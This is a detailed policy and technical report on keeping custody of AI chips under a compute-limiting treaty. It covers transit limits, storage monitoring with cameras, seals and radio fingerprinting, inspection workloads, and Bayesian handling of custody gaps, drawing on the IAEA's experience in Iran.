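**The mistyped numbers** belong to dead modules, whose labels staff had to read by eye. In one case, a clerk typed 1320923014726 instead of 1320923014762. The software suggests a match because the two numbers are similar and the module is in the right slot. An inspector has to compare the board with its photograph, because a host could give a dummy a nearly correct number and call it a typing mistake. Both boards match their photographs, so the inspector records the corrections and closes the entries.

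**The swapped module** failed after registration. A technician replaced it with a spare from the host's declared stock but didn't record the repair. The facility therefore has a genuine chip that wasn't on the shipping list, and the old module is still at the host's data centre. The inspectors have to trace both, so they see the old module on the second day, record its location and move the spare's entry from the host's stock to the facility. Otherwise the register would show the spare in two places.

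**The delayed crate** contains three modules that failed at registration and that the host packed separately from their servers. The van carrying it behind the last convoy broke down. The escorts stayed with it, and the crate arrives ten hours late with its seal intact. The inspectors identify the modules and close the three entries.

**The unexplained module** should be in slot 3 of server 402, but the slot is empty. The crate's seal is intact and the crate weighs the same as it did at packing, so someone probably removed the module before the crew closed the lid. The packing-room video doesn't show the inside of the server, and a joint search doesn't find the module. On day 14, the inspectorate reports the case to the member governments.

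One lost H100 is probably not enough reason to end a treaty, but its entry should stay open, and the host shouldn't be able to close it by offering another chip. The missing chip's public key goes on a watch list in case the chip answers a challenge at another site. The chip also counts towards the host's total of missing chips across all shipments. If that total passes 16, the host could have an undeclared covered cluster, and the parties then need a way to restore confidence without the missing chips.

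The parties can copy a practice that the OPCW introduced in 2017, which gives every discrepancy its own reference key so that states can discuss an open case without mentioning classified information. The OPCW's deadlines would be too long for AI chips, though. States have 90 days to answer a request for clarification about a declaration, and in that time 16 hidden H100s could perform 10^22 operations 12 times over.

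Queries can also drag on if poor answers have no consequences. OPCW reports that between April 2014 and the end of 2024, its staff raised 26 issues about Syria's chemical weapons declaration and resolved only seven. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and a substantial amount of munitions. A chip host could likewise keep correcting its records whenever inspectors found a discrepancy. The inspectorate should therefore accept late corrections but count them, and inspect a host more often if the count is unusually high.

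### Chips that are always in transit

A host could exploit the time between departure and arrival to hide chips. Suppose it runs 128 chips in an undeclared building. When inspectors visit site A, the host tells them that the chips have just left for site B. When they visit site B, it tells them that the chips have already left for site A. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so the host never has to show inspectors the chips.

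In Baker's outline of how chip accounts could work, chips may be outside declared facilities only while in transit, and transit has a time limit. For a 48-hour journey, the limit could be 60 hours, to leave some room for breakdowns. After that, the register would automatically change the chips' status from "in transit" to "missing", whatever excuse the host gave.

A time limit alone isn't enough, because the host could record an arrival and send the chips straight out again. Baker therefore suggests requiring facilities to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. If a journey takes two days and the holding period is 30 days, a chip can be in transit for at most 2 days in every 32, or about 6 per cent of the time. During the other 30 days, inspectors can ask to see it.

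The length of the holding period should depend on how often inspectors visit. If they come at random times, on average once every 30 days, a 30-day holding period has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one visit (1 − e^−1). A 90-day period would raise this to 95 per cent, but it would inconvenience owners with a good reason to move chips again. Emergency moves would need an exception, and each one could trigger an inspection at the destination to discourage abuse.

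The host could still invent a shipment after hearing which chips the inspectors want to see. Baker compares his holding period with the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", which deal with this problem. A nuclear plant's operator regularly submits a record of its material in a form it can't later change. It doesn't know when the next inspection will be, so it can't adjust the record to suit the inspectors.

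Each facility could submit a list of its chips at 18:00 every day, or a hash of the list if the details are secret. If inspectors announce a visit at 09:00 and ask for a chip on the previous evening's list, the facility would have to produce it or show that it left during the night. The draft agreement would also require the host to give 14 days' notice of any such shipment, so an unannounced one would itself be a violation, except in an emergency.

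### When the sender and receiver collude

Matching the two records is useful because a false entry normally requires two people to agree on the same lie to go unnoticed in the comparison. A government that controls both sites can easily arrange this. For example, the host could keep 16 chips from a shipment of 4,096 while the receiving site signs for all of them, and the records would still match.

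One defence is to hold the receiver responsible for every chip it signs for, as with an independent carrier. This works less well within one country, where the same government is responsible for the chips before and after the move.

The inspectorate can also withhold the sender's list until the receiver has submitted its own. This stops a lazy or dishonest clerk from copying the expected numbers, but two colluding sites can still exchange the list privately.

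Only evidence that neither site controls can expose well-planned collusion. Inspectors can pick identifiers from the matched list and ask the receiving site to show them those chips, as Baker proposes. If they check every chip on arrival, they will notice that 16 are missing. The danger is greater for routine transfers, which inspectors don't attend, because they may see only a sample of the chips weeks later. By then, the host may blame the loss on something that happened after delivery, so the facility's daily lists and the cameras at its exits become important.

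Other evidence is more likely to expose large thefts than small ones. A missing truckload would make the facility's power meter read about 3 per cent less than expected at full load, which inspectors might notice. If only 16 chips were missing, the difference would be 0.4 per cent, and ordinary changes in workload would hide it.

Baker lists several ways to look for the missing chips, including satellite images, checks on purchases of data-centre equipment, interviews and tips from insiders. The chips' maker could also tell the inspectorate if a chip that is supposedly in storage turns up in a warranty claim from another address.

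The nuclear record suggests that outside information matters a great deal when a state controls the paperwork. Baker found four states in which the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. A tip about chips would be most useful if it named a place or a serial number, because inspectors could check it against a list that the host had already signed.

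## Watching chips in storage

After the records have been matched, the 512 crates may stay in the monitored facility for years. Inspectors can follow a truck for two days, but staying beside the crates for years would be impractical, so most of the monitoring has to rely on a well-designed building and a few instruments.

### A building that is easy to check

The crates, stacked three high, would cover about 165 square metres, so a hall of 400 square metres would leave room for aisles. Before the first crate arrives, inspectors would compare the floor plan with the building and measure rooms from both sides of each wall to find hidden spaces. The IAEA does similar checks at nuclear plants, called design information verification, and starts them during construction.

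The hall should have one loading door and one staff door, with seals and alarms on the emergency exits. The IAEA's guidance on controlling nuclear material inside a facility also covers ventilation ducts, drains and waste disposal points. It suggests fitting fine metal mesh over ducts so that removing it would be detected. A chip module is small enough to need the same precaution. The guidance also asks operators to plan how to check people who leave during an evacuation, because a fire alarm sends everyone out without the usual searches. The IAEA wrote this advice to help operators catch dishonest employees. In a chip store, the operator is also a suspect, so inspectors would have to check that the mesh and alarms are in place.

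The hall's power supply can be kept too small to run many chips. Lights, cameras and a dehumidifier need only a few kilowatts. If a sealed breaker limits the hall to 10 kilowatts, the host could run at most one server, and only by switching everything else off. Its eight chips would need about 15 days to reach the approval level of 10^22 operations. A meter would show the extra load immediately. A thermometer would also help, because 10 kilowatts would warm the air in a hall four metres high by about a degree every three minutes, ignoring the heat that the walls and crates absorb. The benches for testing arrivals need far more than 10 kilowatts, so they should be in another room with its own supply.

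Crates should pass through separate zones for received, checked and outgoing items, and move between zones only after an inspector has signed the record. Otherwise the host could slip an untested crate among the tested ones. Nuclear operators control dummy fuel assemblies for a similar reason. Dead modules, scrapped servers and empty crates would need their own locked area.

### Cameras, triggers and review

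The IAEA counted 1,563 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2018 and monitored 137 facilities remotely (IAEA 2020). Both numbers have probably changed since then, partly because the agency has almost finished replacing an older generation of cameras.

When the agency moved from analogue video to digital cameras in the 1990s, it wanted a system that could authenticate and encrypt its images, detect changes in the scene, respond to events such as a door opening, and keep working on a battery, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A chip store could use the same features.

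1. Each camera sits in a sealed, tamper-indicating housing. It takes a picture every five minutes, signs it with a private key and stores a copy.
2. If a door opens, an electronic seal reports a break or something moves, the camera takes a picture every second until the hall is quiet again.
3. The camera sends its pictures over an encrypted link to the inspectorate, along with a report on its own battery and condition.
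4. Software picks out the pictures that show activity, and an inspector compares them with the work the host had announced.

Eight cameras would take about 841,000 routine pictures a year. At one second per picture, a reviewer would need 234 hours to check them all. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software for this task at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reports a substantial saving in inspectors' time but doesn't say how much. A host could try to learn which movements the software doesn't flag, so an inspector should also check a random sample of the unflagged pictures.

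Each camera should also be in another camera's view, so that the host can't put a screen in front of one lens without another camera recording it.

Remote transmission is most useful when inspectors can't travel. In the year to June 2025, it helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine. It also lets technicians spot a deteriorating device and replace it before it fails.

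### Two systems that fail separately

Even a reliable camera fails occasionally. A surveillance system that was down for 0.1 per cent of the year would leave gaps totalling almost nine hours, long enough to empty much of the hall. Two systems with the same failure rate would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year, if their failures were unrelated.

The IAEA calls this arrangement dual containment and surveillance, and recently approved it for a dry storage facility in Brazil. For chips, the cameras could work alongside electronic seals on the doors or a laser curtain around the stacks. Each crate could also sit on a scale. The IAEA's guidance suggests networked weight sensors for containers of nuclear material. A scale would record when someone lifted the crate or took out a module, even if they then replaced it with a dummy of equal weight.

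The two systems shouldn't share a battery or a network cable, or be serviced on the same day. The guidance warns operators against servicing exit monitors and cameras in the same area at the same time, and says no single person should be able to control every surveillance system. If both systems fail, there is a gap in the chain of custody and inspectors must check the chips directly.

### What the host may not want to show

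A camera also records faces, working hours, equipment and the number of crates that come and go. A military host may refuse to let such pictures leave the building. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing them, but the inspectors, whom the host also distrusts, can still see them.

The cameras could have a narrower view, covering only the loading door and a metre of floor on either side. They could still show a crate leaving, but not someone opening a crate at the back of the hall, so the crate seals would matter more.

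The host might also offer to send pictures only when a trigger goes off. The inspectors would then depend on the trigger, because a host that could open the door without setting it off would leave no picture. A better compromise is for the cameras to keep taking routine pictures but store them on site under joint seals. Each day the inspectors would receive the triggered pictures and a hash of every other picture. If a question arose later, the inspectors could ask for the pictures from a particular hour and check them against the hashes.

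The objection seems manageable for storage because the chips are switched off, the host can remove the drives, and the inspectors already know how many crates there are. It would be much harder to answer in a working data centre, where a camera might see screens, cabling and the people who run secret projects.

### A room's radio fingerprint

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs no pictures. They developed it mainly for stored nuclear warheads but also name data centres as a possible use.

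Like *Anti-Tamper Radio*, the method detects movement by the change it makes in the pattern of reflected radio waves, but it covers a whole room rather than the inside of a server's case. A fixed pattern would be poor evidence for someone checking remotely, because the host could record the correct signal and replay it after emptying the room. Tobisch and colleagues therefore added 20 small aluminium mirrors, each turned by a motor. Each combination of mirror positions gives the room a different fingerprint, as each new laser angle did for the blocks of glass beads.

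The inspection works in four steps.

1. The inspector installs the mirrors and antennas, and the room is closed.
2. She chooses combinations of mirror positions at random and records the room's response to each. The host must not learn which ones she chose.
3. After she has left, she sends the host one combination at a time. The host's equipment sets the mirrors, measures the response and returns it within a short time limit.
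4. If the response is close enough to her earlier measurement, she accepts it and deletes that combination from her list.

She can also send combinations that aren't on her list. She can't check those answers, but the host doesn't know which ones they are, so it has to answer every query correctly. The queries should be perhaps a minute apart, so the host has no time to move anything and put it back.

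Each response consists of the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. The difference between an old response a and a new response b is the Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Noise, temperature and humidity make this distance greater than zero even in an undisturbed room. The researchers measured the normal variation over four weeks and set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above its mean.

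The test used a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, which held empty steel drums. Moving one drum by about a millimetre was enough to push the average response past the threshold. Moving it about 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing a drum altogether. The method is therefore very sensitive, but an alarm doesn't show whether a crate has been removed or has only shifted.

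The inspectors don't have to trust the equipment left behind. It needs no secret keys or tamper-resistant sensors, because the host can answer correctly only if the room is unchanged or the host can predict the response.

### Attacks and limits

To predict responses, the host could try measuring every combination in advance, but the researchers estimate that there are more than 10^18 effectively different ones, which would take about 13 billion years at 0.4 seconds each. The host could also build an identical room, though inspectors can make the original harder to copy by bringing in irregular objects such as balls of crumpled foil. A full physical simulation would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly a thousand times more than the largest simulations of the time handled.

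Machine learning is the most serious threat. The researchers trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million responses, and the best, a neural network, could not fool the inspector with 16 or 20 mirrors. By extending the trend, they estimated that it would need about 3 million responses to succeed against 16 mirrors, which would take around two weeks to collect, and about 11 million against 20 mirrors, which would take around eight weeks.

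Eight weeks is too short for a chip store, where the host could collect about 79 million responses in a year. More mirrors would help. If the two estimates lie on a power law, the number of responses needed grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of mirrors, so about 28 mirrors would be enough for a year and 42 for ten. But two extrapolated estimates are weak evidence that 42 mirrors would be enough for ten years, and models have improved since 2023. The researchers published their raw measurements, so others can try stronger attacks.

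The stability test also lasted only four weeks and took place indoors, so it doesn't show how the fingerprint would drift over several years as crates settle and motors wear. If the normal variation followed a bell curve, hourly checks would give about 12 false alarms a year. The inspector could repeat the check with another secret combination before sending anyone, although this wouldn't help if the room had slowly changed.

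Nobody has shown that the method works in a hall of 400 square metres. The inspectors could instead use containers of the size tested. Each would hold sixteen crates, stacked two high, with space at one end for the mirrors, so the shipment would fill 32 containers, one truckload in each. Every container would need its own equipment, and any authorised opening would require a new set-up visit.

Metal server casings would block much of the signal, so the radio check probably couldn't detect a missing module directly. It would instead detect that someone had entered the container to remove it. The method therefore works well alongside crate seals in storage that nobody needs to open, but poorly in storage that people enter often.

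### Keeping watch for years

Long storage requires maintenance that a 48-hour journey doesn't. Batteries run down, so technicians should replace them well before they fail, and never in both surveillance systems on the same day. Passive seals on the crates avoid most of this maintenance, and the IAEA designs its own so that inspectors can read them years later. Inspectors could still replace a fifth of the crate seals each year, about 102, examining each old seal before fitting the new one. This would give a host less time to study any one seal and let the inspectorate introduce better designs.

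The IAEA advises operators to withdraw access promptly when employees change jobs, and a chip store should also change any codes those employees knew. Inspectors change jobs too, so someone who opens a crate eight years later will have only the register and its photographs to go by. The inspectorate must therefore keep those files readable.

The host will sometimes need to take a server out for repair. Nuclear Engineering International describes a method that doesn't require inspectors to travel to the site. The facility's operator detaches or attaches an electronic seal in front of a camera, while software guides the steps and the system stores the seal data with the video. In a chip store, the operator could remove crate 217 the same way while an inspector watches remotely. The crate's eight chips would then count as unconfirmed.

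Between full inventories, the IAEA recommends checking the location, identity and seals of a random sample of items, and doing so more often where earlier checks found many irregularities. Inspectors at a chip store should arrive at short notice and ask to see crates on the previous evening's list. On an ordinary nuclear inspection, inspectors take about half an hour to get through security and then attend a meeting. The host of a chip store could use a similar delay to move something out, so the exits should close to outgoing goods as soon as the inspectors announce themselves.

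### How many inspection days storage needs

The following estimate for the 512 crates uses assumed workloads.

- A routine visit takes two inspectors one day to check the exits, door seals, cameras and a few random crates.
- Four unannounced checks a year take the same effort.
- A yearly inventory takes ten inspector-days. Reading all 512 crate seals takes about four, at five hours of useful work a day, and challenging the chips in 45 servers takes the other six.
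- With remote monitoring, the routine visits fall to four a year for maintenance, and six alarms a year require a visit.

| Plan | Visits a year | Inspector-days on site | How long a theft could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | 57 | 122 | Up to a week |
| Monthly visits | 17 | 42 | Up to a month |
| Remote monitoring | 15 | 38 | Minutes or hours, if a sensor detects it |

Reviewing pictures would add about 11 days a year to each plan, if each day of recordings took 15 minutes to review. Remote monitoring saves little time compared with monthly visits, but 16 stolen chips could perform about 4 × 10^22 operations in a month. Weekly visits would catch such a theft at about the time the chips reached 10^22 operations. A stolen truckload would reach that total in less than a day, so only remote monitoring or a permanent guard could give warning in time. Keeping two inspectors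 on site around the clock would take 2,190 inspector-days a year.

Visits may take longer than assumed. The IAEA's 3,011 field verifications in 2018 averaged 4.5 days. At that rate, remote monitoring would require about 68 inspector-days on site, and weekly visits would require about 257.

A million chips would fill 244 stores of this size. Based on the table's figures, remote monitoring would take about 9,300 inspector-days a year and weekly visits about 29,800. IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Fewer, larger stores would reduce the total, because one visit could cover many more crates. Baker's rough calculations for data centres similarly put the direct costs of inspection at or below those that states have accepted for nuclear safeguards.

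## Restoring confidence after a gap in custody

If one truck journey in 100 went wrong, moving a million chips would produce about 78 custody gaps. Most would probably be innocent, but inspectors couldn't tell which ones at first, so they need a procedure that works whether the host is unlucky or dishonest.

### Five kinds of gap

*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence* (Bean, Blair and Pickett, 2014) treats continuity of knowledge as a level of confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. Confidence is highest just after inspectors have verified an item. It declines with time, recovers at each new check and drops suddenly when equipment fails. Below some threshold, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier knowledge and have to verify the item again in full.

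Five kinds of custody gap are likely with chips. They differ in how much they reduce confidence and in whether inspectors can tell when the gap began and ended.

| Gap | What inspectors lose | What limits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | Assurance about the contents of one container | The last time someone read the seal, or the seal's own log |
| Failed camera | The view of one area | The times of the last and next pictures |
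| Late truck | Knowledge of where the chips were | The last and next confirmed positions |
| Missing record | Knowledge of who held a chip, or which chip it was | The signed entries before and after |
| Refused access | Every check that needs an inspector on site | Nothing the inspectors control |

When several methods protect the same item, Bean and colleagues combine them as a weighted average, where Cᵢ is the confidence in each method and wᵢ is its weight:

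C = Σ wᵢCᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a crate has a seal that gives 90 per cent confidence and a camera that gives 80 per cent. Averaged with equal weights, they give 85 per cent. If the camera fails, its confidence falls to zero and the average drops to 45 per cent. Bean and colleagues prefer this averaging to the IAEA's rule for dual systems, which, as they interpret it, treats one failed device as a complete loss of continuity.

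A partial loss is more realistic, but the formula estimates its size poorly. It assigns less confidence to the seal and camera together than to the seal alone, although a host would find it harder to evade both. It also halves confidence when the camera fails, even though the seal is as good as before. Bean and colleagues call the formula a significant simplification and say the subject needs more rigorous analysis. They also leave open what inspectors should conclude if a seal looks broken but the camera recorded nothing unusual. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, handles that kind of question better.

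### From freezing the chips to recording the doubt

The same five steps can follow any of these gaps.

1. **Freeze.** The affected chips stay where they are, under new seals and in view of both sides. Nobody may switch them on, repair them or move them. Their status in the register changes to "unconfirmed", and the inspectors keep the damaged seal or failed camera as evidence.
2. **Bound.** The inspectors work out the most that a prepared host could have done in the time. The host gives a written account before it sees the inspectors' evidence, so that it can't fit its story to what they know.
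3. **Re-verify.** The inspectors repeat the registration checks on every affected chip, because a sample could miss a small loss.
4. **Decide.** Someone who wasn't escorting the shipment decides, by a fixed deadline, whether to restore the chips' status, restrict their use or refer the case to the member governments.
5. **Record.** Any remaining doubt stays in the chips' entries, where later inspectors will see it.

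Freezing has to come first, or the items may leave before anyone understands what went wrong, as the container did at Jülich.

Re-verification can almost fully restore knowledge of the chips' identity, number and completeness, because these are facts about the present. It can't rule out covert use, a copied private key or a change hidden inside the die, because all three can leave the test results unchanged.

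### Iran since 2021

The IAEA has had both kinds of loss in Iran. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted much closer monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. In February 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access beyond declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Some cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement.

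The IAEA later said it had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors who returned could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they had no independent record of how many Iran had made. The agency proposed establishing a new baseline but warned that this would take considerable time and leave some uncertainty. More than five years after its access ended, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says the agency still can't give any information on the current number of centrifuges.

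The second loss began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the other 8, so their starting figure was already slightly uncertain.

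According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. In July 2025, it told Iran that a check was already overdue. It proposed that Iran first send a special report on its uranium, along with updated design information for the damaged facilities, and that the two sides then agree on how inspectors could verify the report. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) notes that Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report after events such as attacks or earthquakes.

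In September 2025, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and inspectors returned to some of the undamaged facilities. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities since the attacks. The other was a site in early construction with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the damaged facilities. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency said it could not confirm the purpose of activity at damaged sites without access.

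The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. It has since regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In its 13 November report, the agency said it could not conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By then, a check on the highly enriched uranium was about 16 months overdue.

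*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the report from the Iranian news site Tabnak, notes that the agency's statement doesn't prove diversion. It also says that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, suggested in October that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help solve the practical problems at the damaged sites. In its November report, the agency encouraged Iran to take "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

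Inspectors can still measure the uranium if Iran presents it, unlike the history of centrifuge production. But if they find less than they expect, they may struggle to tell how much the bombing destroyed or scattered and how much someone removed. A missile strike or fire at a data centre would cause the same difficulty, because chips that no longer respond could have been burnt, buried or removed.

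The recovery procedure can't help with chips that the host declared but inspectors never registered, because inspectors have no earlier knowledge of them to restore. Those chips need a first inspection. The IAEA has the same problem with a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the attacks on Iran began that day. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

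### A truck out of sight for 90 minutes

Suppose police stop the convoy in the hypothetical shipment, and the escorts lose sight of truck 14 and its 128 chips. Its tracker signal cuts out. The truck reappears 90 minutes later, 40 kilometres farther along the route. The electronic seal on its doors is cracked, and the seal's log stops partway through the gap. The driver says that police sent him through a tunnel and that a barrier hit the doors. All 16 crate seals look intact. The servers have no sensors to record their use.

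The inspectors first subtract the driving time from the 90-minute silence. At 90 kilometres per hour, driving 40 kilometres takes about 27 minutes, so the truck could have stood still for up to 63 minutes. Bean and colleagues recommend checking at least twice in the time that a diversion would take. A prepared crew might swap the whole trailer for a duplicate in 15 minutes, so checks should come at least every seven and a half minutes. The usual position reports every minute are frequent enough, but a silence of 90 minutes is far too long.

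The time limit helps more with covert use. If the handling alone takes four hours, the crew couldn't have unpacked, run and repacked the whole truckload in 63 minutes, though it might have run one or two servers. Without sensors, the inspectors should still record all 128 × 1.5 = 192 chip-hours as unverified, about 3 per cent of what an unapproved training run needs.

At the monitored facility, the inspectors repeat the registration and arrival checks on all 16 servers. One team needs about four hours to open the servers and compare the parts with the photographs, and testing on eight benches takes another 40 minutes.

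| Possible violation | Checks | Doubt that remains after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The host kept or swapped chips | All 128 chips sign a challenge and pass the speed test, and their boards match the photographs | Very small |
| Someone removed memory or network cards | Memory test, signed replies from the cards, photographs | Very small |
| Someone changed the firmware | Comparison with the registered hashes | A flaw in approved firmware that only the host knows about |
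| Someone added a part to a board or package | Photographs and X-rays | A change inside the die |
| Someone copied private keys | None | As large as before the checks |
| Someone ran the chips | The time limit | Up to 192 chip-hours |

The speed test makes a swap much less attractive. Even with copied keys, a substitute would have to compute about as fast as an H100, so the host would give up one powerful chip to keep another. The host might still make the swap to get an altered chip into the facility. X-raying all 128 modules would reduce that risk, but would take about 64 hours at the rate assumed for arrival inspections.

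### How much a clean re-check changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation V after inspectors have seen evidence E:

P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / P(E)

P(V) is the probability before the evidence, and P(E | V) is the chance of seeing that evidence if there was a violation. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing it, with or without a violation. The example uses invented figures:

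- One truck journey in 1,000 involves a violation. Three-quarters of violations are theft, swapping or stripping. The rest are covert use, key copying or hidden changes, which leave no trace that the tests can find.
- A journey with a violation has a 50 per cent chance of producing a gap and a damaged seal like those on truck 14. An honest journey has a 1 per cent chance.
- The re-check detects 99 per cent of thefts, swaps and stripped parts, and none of the traceless violations.
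- In 5 per cent of honest truckloads, something fails the re-check because of an ordinary fault. The same applies to truckloads with a traceless violation.

The gap alone raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 4.8%

Applying the rule again after a clean re-check gives the last column.

| What happened | Before the journey | After the gap | After a clean re-check |
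|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, swapping or stripping | 0.075% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| Covert use, copied keys or hidden changes | 0.025% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| No violation | 99.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% |

The clean re-check lowers the probability of theft below what it was before the truck left. It barely affects the probability of a traceless violation, because a clean result is just as likely with one as without. Repeating the same tests wouldn't help, but sensors on the servers would. If the traceless violations were all covert use, and the sensors would record it nine times in ten, a clean sensor record would cut the probability of a traceless violation from 1.2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

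The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of violations. If one journey in 100 involves a violation, the total probability after a clean re-check is about 11.5 per cent instead of 1.3 per cent. Two governments could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about what to do, because one trusted the host less from the start. They should agree on the response to each kind of gap before shipments begin.

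### When doubt remains

| Remedy | What it can do | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Prevents further changes while tests continue | About $6,000 a day for 128 idle chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour |
| Tighter monitoring | Limits the harm from altered chips or copied keys | Takes inspectors' time for as long as the chips are in use |
| Early destruction | Ends any future use of the chips | Costs about $4 million for a truckload and destroys evidence |
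| Formal finding | Puts the case before governments | Doesn't establish what happened to the chips |

**Quarantine** makes sense only while inspectors are waiting for new information, such as a laboratory report on a damaged seal. Time alone doesn't reduce doubt about the chips, so quarantine needs an end date. Otherwise, an inspectorate could use it to punish a host without having to justify a decision.

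**Tighter monitoring** suits truck 14 best. The facility could keep the 128 chips on a separate network and not use their attestation as evidence about other chips. Inspectors could also measure physical fingerprints that they hadn't recorded at registration, which would make a copied key less useful in a later swap.

**Early destruction** goes further. Inspectors must first identify the chips, as at any destruction plant. Once they have closed a chip's entry, any reply signed with its key would reveal that the key had been copied. Negotiators have considered a similar remedy for Iran's uranium. According to Tabnak, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June 2026 that left the fate of the enriched stockpile to a final agreement, with on-site dilution under IAEA supervision among the methods. President Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum was over. Dilution would have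 made the uranium less dangerous, but inspectors would still have had to establish whether Iran had presented all of it.

None of these three remedies can undo covert computation, because the host would keep any model it had trained.

**A formal finding** is mainly useful when the host refuses access or can't explain a serious loss. An agreement should distinguish between a finding that inspectors can't verify compliance and a finding that the host broke the rules. The IAEA's Board of Governors made both findings about Iran on 12 June 2025. It found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material was non-compliance, and that the agency couldn't verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

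In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The referral hadn't restored inspectors' access by late November. A finding against a host can also make it less willing to cooperate. Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's 2025 decision, and The Business Times reports that Iran has accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. A chip host might fear the same, so the agreement should state what a finding permits the other parties to do.

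### Innocent faults and repeated ones

The dispute over Iran is partly about who caused the gap. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the strikes (JNS, *Iran*).

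Iran didn't cause the attacks that ended the inspections, and the IAEA has acknowledged that they created an unprecedented situation, but the uranium is still unverified. Grossi told Iran in February that its cooperation couldn't depend on the removal of perceived threats. A chip agreement should likewise require re-verification after every gap, regardless of fault. If another party caused the gap, for example by attacking a data centre, the host could get more time and the party responsible could pay for the checks, but the chips would count as unconfirmed until the inspectors had finished.

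For ordinary faults, the number of gaps matters more than the explanation for any one of them. If an honest journey has a 1 per cent chance of a gap like truck 14's, a host that sends 32 trucks has about a 28 per cent chance of at least one. It has a 4 per cent chance of two or more and a 0.4 per cent chance of three or more. The inspectorate could therefore respond in stages:

- After one gap, it re-verifies the chips, records the doubt and imposes no penalty.
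- After two, it investigates the cause and replaces the equipment or carrier involved.
- After three, it puts an inspector's car behind every truck at the host's expense, and reports the pattern to the member governments.

These probabilities assume that faults are independent, but a bad batch of seals or a week of storms could easily cause three gaps in honest convoys. The inspectorate should therefore look for a common cause before drawing conclusions about the host. If it finds and fixes one, the gaps should stop. If they continue with new seals and a different carrier, the original explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

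With enough hosts, some honest ones will reach three gaps by bad luck. If 100 honest hosts each sent 32 trucks, the chance that at least one would reach three gaps is about one in three. A third gap should therefore lead to closer escort and an inquiry, but a finding that the host broke the rules should require other evidence.

The host's running total of unverified chip-hours should include even the gaps with a good explanation. At 192 chip-hours each, 36 gaps like truck 14's would be enough for an unapproved training run.
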